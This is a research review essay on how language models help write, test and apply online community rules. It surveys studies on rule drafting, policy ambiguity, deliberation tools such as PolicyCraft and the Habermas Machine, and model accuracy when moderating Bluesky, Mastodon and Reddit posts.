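A model can also derive rules from decisions moderators have already made. In *CHAIRO*, Lu, Mou and Wu (2026) trained a small model to produce cases resembling a given post, using labelled posts that were close in meaning. A second model compared the post with those cases and wrote a rule that covered them. The researchers then retrained the small model with the rules included in its reasoning, and it reached an F1 of 89.2 out of 100. Training without explicit rules gave 83.9, and training with rules a model had written from one post at a time gave 84.7.

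This fits how people write rules, since it is hard to tell from one removed post what was wrong with it. But the rules in *CHAIRO* are steps in the model's reasoning and would make a strange policy. In one example, a user argues that discriminating against people with low exam scores isn't really discrimination. The resulting rule is that "this example" indirectly discriminates against a group through unfair treatment. Users couldn't consult such a rule before posting, because it describes a post that has already been written. *Case as Judge* (2026) replaces written rules in the prompt with an editable library of decided cases.

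Rules drawn from past decisions also carry over any faults in those decisions. If a forum's moderators have always removed criticism of themselves, a model that drafts rules from their decisions will write one against criticizing moderators.

### Two wordings of one policy

The OpenAI loop needs experts to label posts before anyone can find the unclear wording. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to start without those labels. CoPE is a reader model, and its developers used other models to help write the very clear policies they needed to train it. Willner, the former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, also appears in the acknowledgements of the company's 2023 post.

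In a method they call binocular labelling, Chakrabarti and colleagues drafted a policy by hand and asked Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, to reword it as much as possible without changing its meaning. A moderation tool built on GPT-4 then labelled the same posts under each version. Versions with the same meaning should produce the same labels, so where the labels differed, the team read the posts, decided which label was more faithful to the policy, and revised the wording. They repeated this until the labels from the two versions matched with an F1 score above 0.9.

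On the gardening forum, the original rule might forbid "advertising" and the second version "promoting goods or services". A member's praise for a brand of compost could break the second version but not the original. The moderators would then know that they had to decide whether to allow such praise. The main time saving is that they would only need to read the posts for which the two versions gave different results.

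The method can't catch a mistake that both versions share. If the tool takes "members" to include anyone with an account, but the moderators meant people who have taken part for a month, the tool may give a post the same wrong label under both versions, and nobody will look at it. The rewriting model may also change the meaning by accident, in which case the labels may differ even if the original policy is clear. The paper defines a clear policy as one that independent people apply the same way, but its loop stops when two sets of labels from one automated tool agree, so a test with human readers would be useful.

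### Training a model on contradictory policies

A reader model may label posts by how offensive they generally seem instead of applying the policy. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on policies that contradict each other. For each subject, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more permissive versions. For some subjects, they also made small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list that a hate speech policy protects. This produced 15 to 25 policies from one original, and the same post could violate one policy but be acceptable under another.

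A model that has learned only what hate speech usually looks like will get many of these examples wrong, because the right answer for the same post depends on the policy text. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that whether a policy's answers are wise is "immaterial" to the training. This is the right approach for a reader model, but it also means that CoPE would apply a foolish rule as faithfully as a good one.

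CoPE has 9 billion parameters, and its developers estimate that it is about 1% of the size of the leading models. They tested it on posts and policy versions kept out of training. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Hate speech, outside dataset (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 74 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 |
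| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |

These are good results for a model that runs on a single graphics card, though GPT-4o was more than a year old by then. CoPE did worst on harassment, and its developers don't know whether the cause is the subject or their data. GPT-4o scored 30 there because it found only 17% of the violations, though everything it flagged was a violation. The paper also mentions tests on violent threats and drug sales but gives no scores for them.

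The developers' own process produced the labels for every dataset in the table except Ethos, and CoPE had been trained on similar labels and on policies in the same format. On Ethos, CoPE's lead over GPT-4o disappeared. LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, which have built-in definitions of hate speech, scored within two points of CoPE on Ethos, so reading the policy seems to have made little difference on that dataset. The paper doesn't include a version of CoPE trained without contradictions, which would show how much the contradictions contributed.

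Chakrabarti and colleagues worked only in English and left out policies that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. A rule against sharing false gardening advice would be outside the method's scope, as would the seedling exception, which depends on who grew the plant.

By October 2026, researchers were generating training policies in bulk. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) had models expand the category names in public safety datasets into several policy descriptions each, some deliberately different in scope. Models also supplied the verdicts, and people checked their quality. The small model trained on this data writes out its reasoning only for cases it predicts to be hard. On policies from 20 categories kept out of training, it scored 88.2, close to the 88.8 of Gemma 4 26B, a larger Google model. But models produced both the policies and the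 reference verdicts in that test, so the score mainly measures how well one model agrees with others.

### Measuring how unclear a rule is

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, found that asking a model whether a rule is clear works poorly and that applying the rule to cases works better. They ask a varied group of raters whether a policy permits a given case and whether it prohibits it, and combine each rater's answers into a number between 0 and 1. If the average across raters is *x*, the disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). When half of 30 gardeners would allow a post offering seedlings for a donation, the disagreement is 1, the maximum. When 27 of them would allow it, the disagreement is 0.36. The policy's ambiguity is the average disagreement over all the cases.

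The raters can be people, or a model playing people with different views. To compare the two, the researchers wrote 20 policies on speech at universities and took 20 cases from real campus disputes. Thirty Americans judged each policy. The ranking from simulated raters had a correlation of 0.48 with the ranking from people, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model that rated the clarity of each policy directly did much worse, even when prompted to imagine how people might disagree. In another test, the researchers built some policies that sounded clear but divided the raters, and others that sounded unclear but didn't. Direct ratings put these policies in nearly the opposite of the correct order. The researchers designed that test to expose this weakness, so it probably exaggerates how often the problem occurs.

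A correlation of 0.48 from one subject is strong enough to help choose which rules to look at first, but too weak to settle which of two drafts is clearer. In Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, however, a model scored the wording of contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the scores predicted which contracts people later disputed. Dong and colleagues put the accuracy at roughly 0.75, meaning that the score correctly ranks a disputed contract against an undisputed one about three times in four. The model used a checklist that people had designed for such contracts, which may be why it did better than a general question about clarity. A platform could run the same test on its own rules by checking whether those with poor scores attract more appeals.

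Moderators sometimes keep a rule vague deliberately because members can't agree on the details. Dong and colleagues found no evidence that this wins support. In four public consultations on Polis, the more ambiguous proposals did not appeal more to both sides. In a British experiment where an AI system wrote compromise statements for small groups, people were less likely to agree strongly with the ambiguous ones, and opponents hardly changed their minds. These findings are correlations among political proposals and may not hold for a forum's rules.

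*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes having a model rewrite a rule until a set of simulated interpreters agree. The interpreters are one model following 12 different instructions for reading a text, most of them borrowed from American law. The method also penalises unwanted changes, such as extra length. Without such a penalty, the model could most easily end disagreement about seedling sales by banning all mention of plants.

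The rules in that work govern AI systems, but its tests suggest a general difficulty, which is that models can apply the same written rule differently. Five models applied 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the test conversations. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) likewise found that different models label the same material differently under the same written principles. A platform that switches models may need to revise a policy that the previous model applied without trouble.

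### Who settles a disagreement

Finding an ambiguity is easier than knowing how to resolve it. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, using maths tutoring rather than moderation. Two education experts had written a codebook, a set of definitions and examples for sorting what tutors say into 29 types. Six models from different companies applied it to 6,595 remarks, and the researchers collected the ones on which the models disagreed most. Another model then revised the codebook, with varying amounts of help from the experts. To score each version, the researchers had the six models use it to label 4,032 other remarks and compared the results with the experts' own labels.

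| How the codebook was revised | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | None | 53.4% |
| A model revised it alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts checked and edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and explained why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revised it over six months | Not timed separately | 57.8% |

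The model gained nothing by working alone. It had information that the others disagreed about a remark, but not which side the experts would take, so it guessed. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) reports small gains and some new errors on biomedical texts when a model had expert labels to revise against.

The third row of the table is especially relevant to anyone planning to have moderators approve a model's drafts. Experts who checked finished revisions improved them very little. When experts instead judged difficult cases before the model wrote the rules, the results were better than those from the experts' own six months of revision. Judging cases took three times as long as checking revisions, which may explain part of the difference. But answering questions took as long as judging cases and helped less, so time can't be the whole explanation. A forum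 could copy this method without much work by having its moderators decide 60 disputed posts, and explain each decision in a sentence, before a model drafts anything.

It is uncertain how well the result applies to other projects. It comes from one project with two experts. The score measures how well models apply a codebook, so the highest-scoring version might be harder for people to use. The experts had also finished their six months of work before they spent three hours on the disputed remarks. Moderators who have judged a forum's posts for years would have similar knowledge, but the founder of a new forum would not.

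## Studies of people writing rules with AI help

The two experts who worked with He and colleagues had already spent six months on their codebook. Most people who write rules for an online group haven't prepared like that, but those who use WhatsApp now have a chatbot in the app. In *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues watched 20 people in India use that chatbot to write rules for groups they run.

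WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company can't read them, which leaves moderation to each group's administrators. Four of the 20 administrators in the study ran university groups. Five ran groups that the researchers call semi-formal, such as a neighbourhood group, a group for buying beauty products together and a support group for people with albinism. The other 11 ran groups of friends or relatives, which rarely have written rules.

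Each session lasted about an hour. The administrators first asked Meta AI, WhatsApp's built-in assistant, for rules, then thought aloud while revising its answers. Afterwards, they looked at mock-ups of features that WhatsApp doesn't offer, such as a chatbot that reads the group's messages, proposes rules and warns people who break them.

### What the chatbot added and what the administrators forgot

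Most administrators told Meta AI little more than what the group was for. One typical request was "I want some rules for friends' group". The chatbot usually answered with 12 to 15 rules in formal language, under headings such as "Posting Etiquette" and "Consequences". The list contained lines such as "Be respectful and inclusive" and a threat to remove repeat offenders, whatever kind of group the administrator had named.

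Some suggestions were better. Members of the albinism group often sent each other audio messages, but the group had no rule about them. Meta AI suggested keeping them short and speaking slowly and clearly, which impressed the administrator. Another administrator, whose members had been using emojis to make improper hints, planned to adopt a suggested rule about using emojis responsibly. She guessed that thinking through all the hypothetical cases herself would have taken an hour or two.

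These examples give some support to the idea that a model can list problems before a group runs into them. But both groups already had the habit that the rule addressed, and the administrators recognised a good suggestion because they knew about it. Nobody in the study was founding a new group, where it would be harder to tell a useful rule from a useless one.

The administrators also forgot some of their existing rules. The woman who runs the beauty-products group left out her instructions for placing orders. A man whose friends use their group to share job openings left out a ban on sexual and otherwise unsuitable material, which he had introduced after an incident.

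The administrators left out both rules even though they knew about them, and Meta AI could not have known about either. A tidy list of 15 rules probably leads people to check the listed rules without asking what is missing. Taboola's reviewers may have done the same with the finance rules. An administrator can reduce this risk by pasting the old rules into the first request. Nayak and colleagues suggest that platforms ask a few questions about the group's size, formality, common problems and existing rules before the model writes anything.

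Much of the editing concerned tone. One university administrator found the first draft "very lenient" and asked for stricter rules with consequences, because he thought students would ignore anything milder. Administrators of friends' groups instead asked for friendlier wording, emojis and far fewer rules. One wanted three or four single lines that would fit in the group's description. An administrator who finds it hard to express herself was glad of the help with wording, regardless of her opinion of the rules.

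The chat format made rules hard to edit. To change one rule, administrators had to scroll back through a long message, find the rule and describe it to the chatbot, and they couldn't easily compare versions. Several thought it would be quicker to make small changes by hand. An ordinary text editor would solve most of these problems, so they are weak evidence about whether models are good at drafting rules.

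Administrators also wanted a version they could paste into the group with no sign that AI had written it, perhaps only to avoid having to delete lines such as "Here are your rules". But members who don't know where a rule came from are less likely to ask whether anybody thought about it.

### Groups that don't want written rules

Meta AI proposed a rule for one family's WhatsApp group that members "should support each other through thick and thin". The administrator deleted it because relatives don't need a rule for that. The administrator of a friends' group removed a rule about permanent bans, which he couldn't imagine using. He also expected his friends to mock him for posting any rules, even friendly ones.

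The administrator of a group of 15 friends would not have valued the drafted rules more if a better model had written them, because everyone in a group that small can see what is going on and a private conversation usually settles a problem. The administrator of a university group with several hundred messages to read may not know the person who posted an advertisement, and can cite a written rule when stepping in. Administrators of large, formal groups valued the drafts much more, along with the mock-ups of tools for spotting trouble.

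One mock-up asked the administrator to let the chatbot read the group's messages so that it could write more specific rules. Even administrators of university groups, who saw little danger in sharing messages about exam timetables, felt they had no right to consent for everyone. They wanted members to give their own consent and be able to withdraw it. Some would have suspended access during elections or emotional discussions. Almost all refused to share messages about politics or health, though most were happy to share links to news articles. Many thought the group's name, size and description would give the chatbot enough information. With only that information, the chatbot would write fairly generic rules unless administrators supplied the details themselves.

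They felt similarly about adopting a rule that the chatbot proposed. The administrator of a large friends' group said she would look for agreement in the group first, and others wanted to consult their fellow administrators. Their reason was that such a rule would not have come from their own judgement or from a member's request, which is close to the argument from participation.

### Handing over the awkward conversations

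The remaining mock-ups dealt with enforcement. In one, the chatbot offered to warn someone who had broken a rule. A woman who runs a large group of computer science students, most of them men, liked this idea. Members sometimes posted adult jokes, and she feared they would harass her if she objected herself. Others wanted the chatbot to play the "bad cop" with a close friend or an elderly relative. But one administrator thought a message from a chatbot to his friends would amount to censorship, and some university administrators doubted students would take it seriously.

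Nayak and colleagues interpret these reactions as a division of labour, in which administrators leave counting and flagging to AI and deal with people themselves. That fits most of the interviews, but the woman with the computer science group wanted to hand the confrontation over to AI as well. Administrators seem to have chosen based on how an awkward conversation would affect them. They wanted to write a warning themselves when that would preserve a friendship, but some preferred to let a machine do it when writing it would expose them to abuse.

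Several administrators saw how reports on rule-breaking could help them revise rules. One said that if many members kept posting something the rules didn't mention, he might ban it or start a separate group for it. Another thought the reports could reveal rules that went too far. But they wanted the reports to give more than a total, because twenty political messages in one evening call for a different response from twenty spread over a month.

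Most administrators of large groups also liked a mock-up of a weekly summary, but few planned to use it. It is easy to approve of a feature without intending to use it, so everything they said about the mock-ups calls for caution. Many also worried that a chatbot would misread sarcasm, film references and messages that mix languages. These fears are uncertain too, because the administrators used Meta AI only in English and showed it no real conversations.

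The study has other limits. The administrators were mostly urban, and all had attended college or were still there. The researchers interviewed one administrator per group and no ordinary members, so members' views are missing. Meta AI ran on Llama 3.2, an older model. A newer one might respond with better questions before drafting, though administrators would still have to tell it how their group places orders. Most importantly, the researchers didn't track how the rules worked in use. The audio-message rule sounds excellent, but we don't know whether it made anyone's messages shorter.

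Nayak and colleagues name only one earlier project on using AI to create group rules, *Decentralized Governance for Virtual Community(DeGov4VC)* by Xiang, Fan and colleagues (2023). Nayak and colleagues describe it as AI agents that help write rules in virtual-reality communities. Its abstract describes a virtual community where people's daily activity sorts them into groups and makes plants grow, and a framework for letting those people influence community decisions. Interviews with sixteen people shaped the framework, and AI agents then helped to test it. A few of the people involved thought it improved their experience. The abstract does not mention a language model or any rule written by an agent, so the project is weak evidence about drafting rules with AI.

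### Arguing over cases in PolicyCraft

An administrator with a chatbot can produce rules without asking any members. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead built a website where members write their own rules together by arguing over specific cases.

Anyone can add a case to a rule. Members then label whether the current rule allows the case, forbids it or leaves it unclear. They also vote on what should happen, regardless of the current rule. When the label and the majority vote don't match, a yellow message suggests editing the rule.

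On the gardening forum, somebody might add the case of a member selling six spare tomato seedlings for the price of the pots. Members would probably label this forbidden under the "no advertising" rule. If most of them voted to allow it, the rule would need an exception. If they labelled it unclear but agreed that it should be allowed, they would only need to fix the wording. If most were unsure how to vote, no message would appear, because rewording a rule is pointless until people know what they want. Members can't see others' votes on a case until they have voted themselves.

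The researchers tested PolicyCraft in two university classes, where 68 students wrote rules for using generative AI in their coursework. A random half of each class used PolicyCraft, and the other half used a simpler version in which students could write, edit and discuss rules but had no special tools for cases. Both groups started from the same three rules. After three days, each group voted on the rules it had written. A rule passed if its votes for minus its votes against exceeded half the number of students in the group, so a rule in a group of 20 needed at least 11 more votes for than against.

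| | Class 1, simpler version | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, simpler version | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules in the final vote | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules that passed | 7 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Share that passed | 23% | 74% | 37% | 73% |
| Average entropy of the votes | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Entropy here measures how evenly a group's votes split. If *p* is the share of votes in favour, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 1 for an even split, about 0.30 for a vote of 18 to 1, and 0 for a unanimous vote. A rule that everybody rejects also scores 0, so low entropy can mean that people agreed a rule was bad.

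PolicyCraft's groups passed a much larger share of their rules. In the second class, however, almost the same number passed, eight against seven, and the groups differed mainly in how many rules failed. The homework may have contributed to this difference, because students had to complete at least seven actions in each of three periods. With PolicyCraft, adding a case or explaining a vote counted, while students with the simpler version could only work on rules or join discussions. Some of these students may have proposed weak rules to reach the quota.

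There is better evidence that the cases themselves helped. In a survey afterwards, students who used PolicyCraft rated it easier to follow the reasons behind one another's views than the other groups did. Cases shared by someone else also prompted 32% of their additions and edits to the rules, compared with 19% in the other groups. For example, one early rule required ideas for course projects to come from the students themselves. A student then described a use of AI that this rule would forbid, and most of the group voted to allow that use. Another student rewrote the rule, which passed after a few more changes.

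Students from outside the two classes were less impressed. The researchers asked them to rate the rules that had passed, without saying how the groups had written them, and found no significant difference between the two versions. Some raters thought PolicyCraft's rules were clearer about what was allowed, while others thought they had too much detail to keep track of. Of the two instructors, who also co-wrote the paper, one thought PolicyCraft's rules were much better, while the other found them more careful but repetitive and couldn't say which set was better overall.

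Unsurprisingly, the rules were more popular with the students who wrote them. One rule that passed prohibits AI-generated grading and feedback. It restricts the instructor, and an instructor writing alone would probably not have thought of it.

PolicyCraft has three optional assistants built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. One invents cases that illustrate a rule or expose a flaw in it, another suggests how to revise a rule in light of a case, and the third drafts a new rule from cases the user has chosen. The 32 students who had access to the assistants used them 26 times over the three days. Some liked being prompted to think about both sides, but others preferred to discuss real cases because the invented ones were too similar. The simpler version had no assistants, so the trial can't separate their effect from that of the cases. Their effect was probably small because the students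 used them so little.

The trial is therefore stronger evidence for the way participants worked than for the use of AI. This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that experts improved a codebook most when they judged difficult remarks before a model rewrote it. A forum could combine the two methods by having members vote on cases and then asking a model to write a rule that matches the votes. PolicyCraft's third assistant already does roughly this, but hardly anybody tried it.

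### Drafting from what 1,500 people said

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, gave the model more to do. They wanted policies that most Americans could support, and used GPT-4 to turn the public's answers into clauses:

1. Between 250 and 300 people, chosen to resemble the US population, read about an issue on a platform called Remesh, write answers to questions about it and vote on each other's answers. Nobody can read everything, so software estimates how each person would have voted on the rest.
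2. The software picks out answers with support across demographic groups. GPT-4 summarises them and writes clauses, and the software finds the answer most closely related to each clause and estimates how well it justifies the clause. The people running the process then choose which clauses to keep.
3. Experts suggest corrections, and the organisers revise the policy.
4. A second panel of 250 to 300 people comments on the new version, and the organisers revise it again.
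5. A third panel of 1,000 people votes on the result.

The second step uses bridging-based ranking, which scores each answer by its support in the group that supports it least, so that a large group can't outvote a small one. On the gardening forum, an answer supported by 90% of hobbyists and 40% of nursery owners would score 40. An answer supported by 70% of hobbyists and 65% of nursery owners would score 65 and rank higher, even if hobbyists made up nearly the whole forum.

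Konya and colleagues ran the process three times, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and vaccines. Each run took about two weeks, and recruiting participants cost around $10,000. The three policies won the support of 75%, 81% and 78% of the final panels, and support was at least 70% in every age group, religion, race, education level and political party they examined. Under a typical clause, the assistant should trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two conflict.

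These figures are high, but there is nothing to compare them with, because the researchers didn't ask a similar panel to vote on a policy written by experts alone or by GPT-4 without the public. Experts and organisers had also changed the text before the vote, so the figures don't measure how good GPT-4's drafts were. Support also depends on when people are asked. In the final panels, it rose each time after participants had gone through the clauses one by one.

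Another difficulty is that people agree with many reasonable-sounding statements, including some that conflict. In one set of results about vaccines, an estimated 55% agreed that an assistant should give people all the available information, and an estimated 55% agreed that it should avoid the subject altogether. If both estimates are right, at least a tenth of the panel agreed with both. A model that turned each popular answer into a clause could write a policy that contradicts itself, and someone would have to catch the contradiction.

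Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their policies are worded too loosely for most organisations to apply directly, that they had no objective measure of quality, and that the organisers' choices greatly affect the result. The process is also designed to find agreement, so it has no direct way to settle questions that divide people but still need a decision, and forums often write rules because they face such questions.

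### The Habermas Machine

The largest experiments on writing from a group's views come from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a system to write statements that people with different opinions could accept. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach mutual understanding through discussion. The participants, who were in the UK, worked in groups of up to five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion, and the system then worked as follows:

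1. One language model wrote a number of possible group statements, such as 32.
2. A second model predicted how each participant would rank those statements, judging from the opinion that the participant had written.
3. The system treated the predictions as ballots in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the statements that did best.
4. The participants ranked these statements and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce a new set, and the group voted again.

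*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The model that predicted rankings was small and dated, but it did better than a large general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on real participants' rankings. A moderator who pastes members' comments into a chatbot and asks for a compromise skips the simulated election.

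In all, 5,734 people took part. They preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI statements. The system also took seconds, while the human mediators took minutes. Groups were less divided after the procedure, but Tessler and colleagues found no such change among people who only shared their opinions with each other. This makes it more likely that the mediation brought people together, rather than just reading what others thought.

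The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight than that. On a forum, this extra weight could protect a few beginners from being ignored by experts, but it could also reward a few members who object to everything.

A forum may have thousands of members, far more than a group of five. Tessler and colleagues warn that if the system simply looked for statements that a large crowd would endorse, it might produce something short and bland. It would also be hard to check that a summary of a thousand opinions hadn't invented some of them. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process with clusters of tables. Participants could inspect the statement at each stage. They have not yet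 shown that this works. They also note that the model may predict rankings less well for people who write in non-standard English, in which case the simulated election would misrepresent their preferences.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator saves a human mediator's time, but participants still have to read, write and come back for the next round. Its solution is to let AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save members a lot of effort, but a forum that adopted it would be delegating to AI both the drafting and the members' part in writing the rules.

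Critics have questioned the aim of reaching consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised around it, and Palomo Hernández argued that any choice of what to optimise builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the results are statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. Participants in the Habermas Machine's experiments never spoke to each other directly, which let them be candid but gave them little chance to build trust.

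For people who write rules, a more basic problem with consensus is that the winning statement may be too vague to apply. A statement that members value both generosity and a forum free of advertising might easily win the simulated election, but moderators still wouldn't know what to do about seedling sales. However, the British experiment that Dong and colleagues studied suggests that vagueness isn't a reliable way to win.

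None of these studies produced rules for a forum. Konya and colleagues wrote policies for an AI assistant, the Habermas Machine generated statements of opinion on political questions, and the students in the PolicyCraft study wrote rules for their coursework. Only the WhatsApp administrators drafted rules for online groups, and they did so without involving the groups' members.

### What each kind of study can show about a drafted rule

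Interviews are a good way to learn why someone keeps or discards a rule. A benchmark could have scored the draft for the friends' group highly, and only a conversation would reveal that the administrator was too embarrassed to post it. But 20 interviews can't show how common that embarrassment is. They are also a poor guide to what people will do later. Some administrators praised a weekly summary they didn't plan to use.

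The class trial came closer to real rule-making because the students knew that their votes would inform the official course policy. It also had a comparison group. However, students in a group read and respond to one another, so one persuasive student can change how everybody votes. The trial is therefore best treated as a comparison of two pairs of groups, which is a very small sample however many students are in them. The instructors turned the most popular rules into official policies, but Kuo and colleagues report votes and opinions from the week of the trial, not how the policies worked over the rest of the semester.

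A large experiment such as the Habermas Machine's can avoid the problem of small samples, because hundreds of groups follow the same procedure. If people see statements on the same question from a model and from a human mediator, the researchers can be fairly confident that a difference in ratings comes from the statements. But each question took about 15 minutes, and nobody had to enforce the answer afterward. People may like a rule's wording when they read it and still disagree about how it applies to the first difficult post.

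Researchers would have to assign whole forums at random to find out whether model-drafted rules work, because all the members of a forum share the same rules. A third of the forums could write or copy rules as they normally do, a third could edit a model's draft, and a third could vote on cases before the model wrote anything. The researchers could then give each forum's moderators the same set of posts and count how often they disagreed. They could also count how many rules each forum rewrote and how many removals members appealed. They would need to keep counting for more than six months, because the goodwill that follows a new rule on Reddit has usually faded by then. Recruiting enough forums would be difficult but realistic. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues persuaded 33 subreddits to join their experiment on guidance for people writing posts.

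## Tests of whether models apply written rules accurately and consistently

A language model that applies a forum's rules to posts can fail in several ways. Its decisions may differ from the moderators', or change when a rule is reworded but its meaning stays the same. Another model may apply the same wording differently. A model may also reach the right decision for a reason unrelated to the rule, in which case it will probably get the next post wrong.

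Success in one respect doesn't guarantee success in the others. A reader model that removed every gardening post containing a price would be consistent, but it would wrongly remove a beginner's question about what compost should cost. Two models may also agree because both learned the same mistake from similar training text.

### A test on Bluesky

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tests for three of these problems on Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. It does not test the effect of rewording. Bluesky marks posts with labels such as "porn", "rude" or "threat". Software applies six of the nine labels in the study, using scores from an outside company's image classifier. Human moderators apply the other three, which cover rudeness, intolerance and threats.

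The researchers assembled four sets of 1,000 posts. The first was a random sample of all Bluesky posts. The second contained posts that Bluesky had labelled, and the third contained unlabelled posts that closely resembled them. The fourth came from verified news outlets, universities and similar organisations, whose posts should rarely break the rules. Two of the researchers labelled all 4,000 posts by hand, and a third settled most of their disagreements. The researchers treated these labels as correct, so they could score Bluesky's own system in the same way as the models.

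The table shows how four models performed when the prompt included the full policy. Anyone can download and run Gemma and Qwen, while Gemini and GPT-5.6 are available only through Google and OpenAI.

| | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, posts resembling labelled ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
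| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 (by design) |

On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, all four models scored 0.92. None of them flagged anything from the verified organisations.

The comparison on random posts depends on very few violations. The recall figures fit 24 rule-breaking posts, of which Gemini found 16, GPT-5.6 found 14, and Bluesky's system found three. The gap between Gemini and Bluesky's system is too wide to be luck, but the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 could easily be. The right answers were also hard to settle. The two researchers, who were not professional moderators, at first disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than they finally judged to break the rules.

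Gemini's precision of 0.55 means that 13 of its 29 flags were false alarms. The researchers counted 1.14 billion Bluesky posts in ten months, and at a rate of 13 false alarms per thousand posts, Gemini would produce nearly 50,000 a day. Bluesky's software applies the self-harm label only when the classifier's score reaches 0.96 out of 1. A platform might choose such a high threshold if it particularly wanted to avoid false alarms. The test shows that Bluesky's system misses a lot of what its own definitions cover, but it doesn't show that Bluesky would prefer Gemini's mistakes.

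### When the policy leaves something out

Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of the policy the models received. The shortest prompt contained only a definition of each label, 242 words in all. Longer prompts added Bluesky's community guidelines (1,574 words), which explain the principles behind the labels, or 1,198 words of detail about what each label covers and excludes.

Models given only the definitions flagged far more random posts than the researchers had. Adding the details roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%, while adding the guidelines helped less. The details may have helped by settling unclear cases. For example, the definition of rudeness covers "crude language" without a constructive purpose, which leaves unclear whether swearing at a broken lawnmower counts. The details exempt swearing that isn't aimed at anyone.

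Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote part of this detail. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' instructions, so the researchers gave the model the image classifier's documentation and Bluesky's labelling code and asked it to write policy points. The improvement is modest evidence that a model can write useful detail from good source material, but the study had no human-written version to compare it with.

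Rules on Mastodon, the best-known network in the Fediverse, can be extremely short on detail. In *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2024), six small open models rated 50,800 posts against the rules of the server each post came from. Servers had about seven rules on average, but a server might have just one, such as "be good". La Cava and Tagarelli observed that with a rule like that, a model may struggle to judge posts at all, or may recommend generally accepted good behaviour that doesn't suit the server. Some administrators write few rules because they want people to speak freely.

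They give no figures for this, but the Bluesky results are consistent with it. "Be good" works among people who already know what it means on their server. A model without that knowledge has to use a standard from its training, and on Bluesky that standard was stricter than the researchers'. On a gardening forum where members routinely insult each other's pruning, for example, a model applying "be good" might remove many of the posts they enjoy.

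### Rules and values on Reddit

Models make a different kind of mistake when rules depend on local knowledge. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on 95 subreddits. For each subreddit, the model was given the rules and shown 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up. In the median subreddit, its answers matched the moderators' decisions 64% of the time. Its precision was 83% and its recall 40%, so moderators had removed most of the comments it flagged, but it missed most of the comments they removed.

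The subreddits differed enormously. GPT-3.5 was right about 82% of comments on r/movies, but on r/askscience it found only 11% of the removals. Moderators there often need to know the subject to judge whether an answer is good enough. (The paper also puts accuracy on r/askscience at 38%, worse than a coin toss. That can't be right if half the comments were removals, because the model's precision there was 87%, and a model whose flags are mostly correct must beat a coin toss on a balanced sample.)

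Model errors didn't cause all of the disagreement. The moderators made their decisions in 2016 and 2017, but the researchers downloaded the rules years later, and some rules had probably changed by then. Moderators also enforce unwritten norms and miss some violations. On r/worldnews, two raters read the comments that GPT-3.5 flagged but moderators left up, and they agreed with the model's decision on 48% of them.

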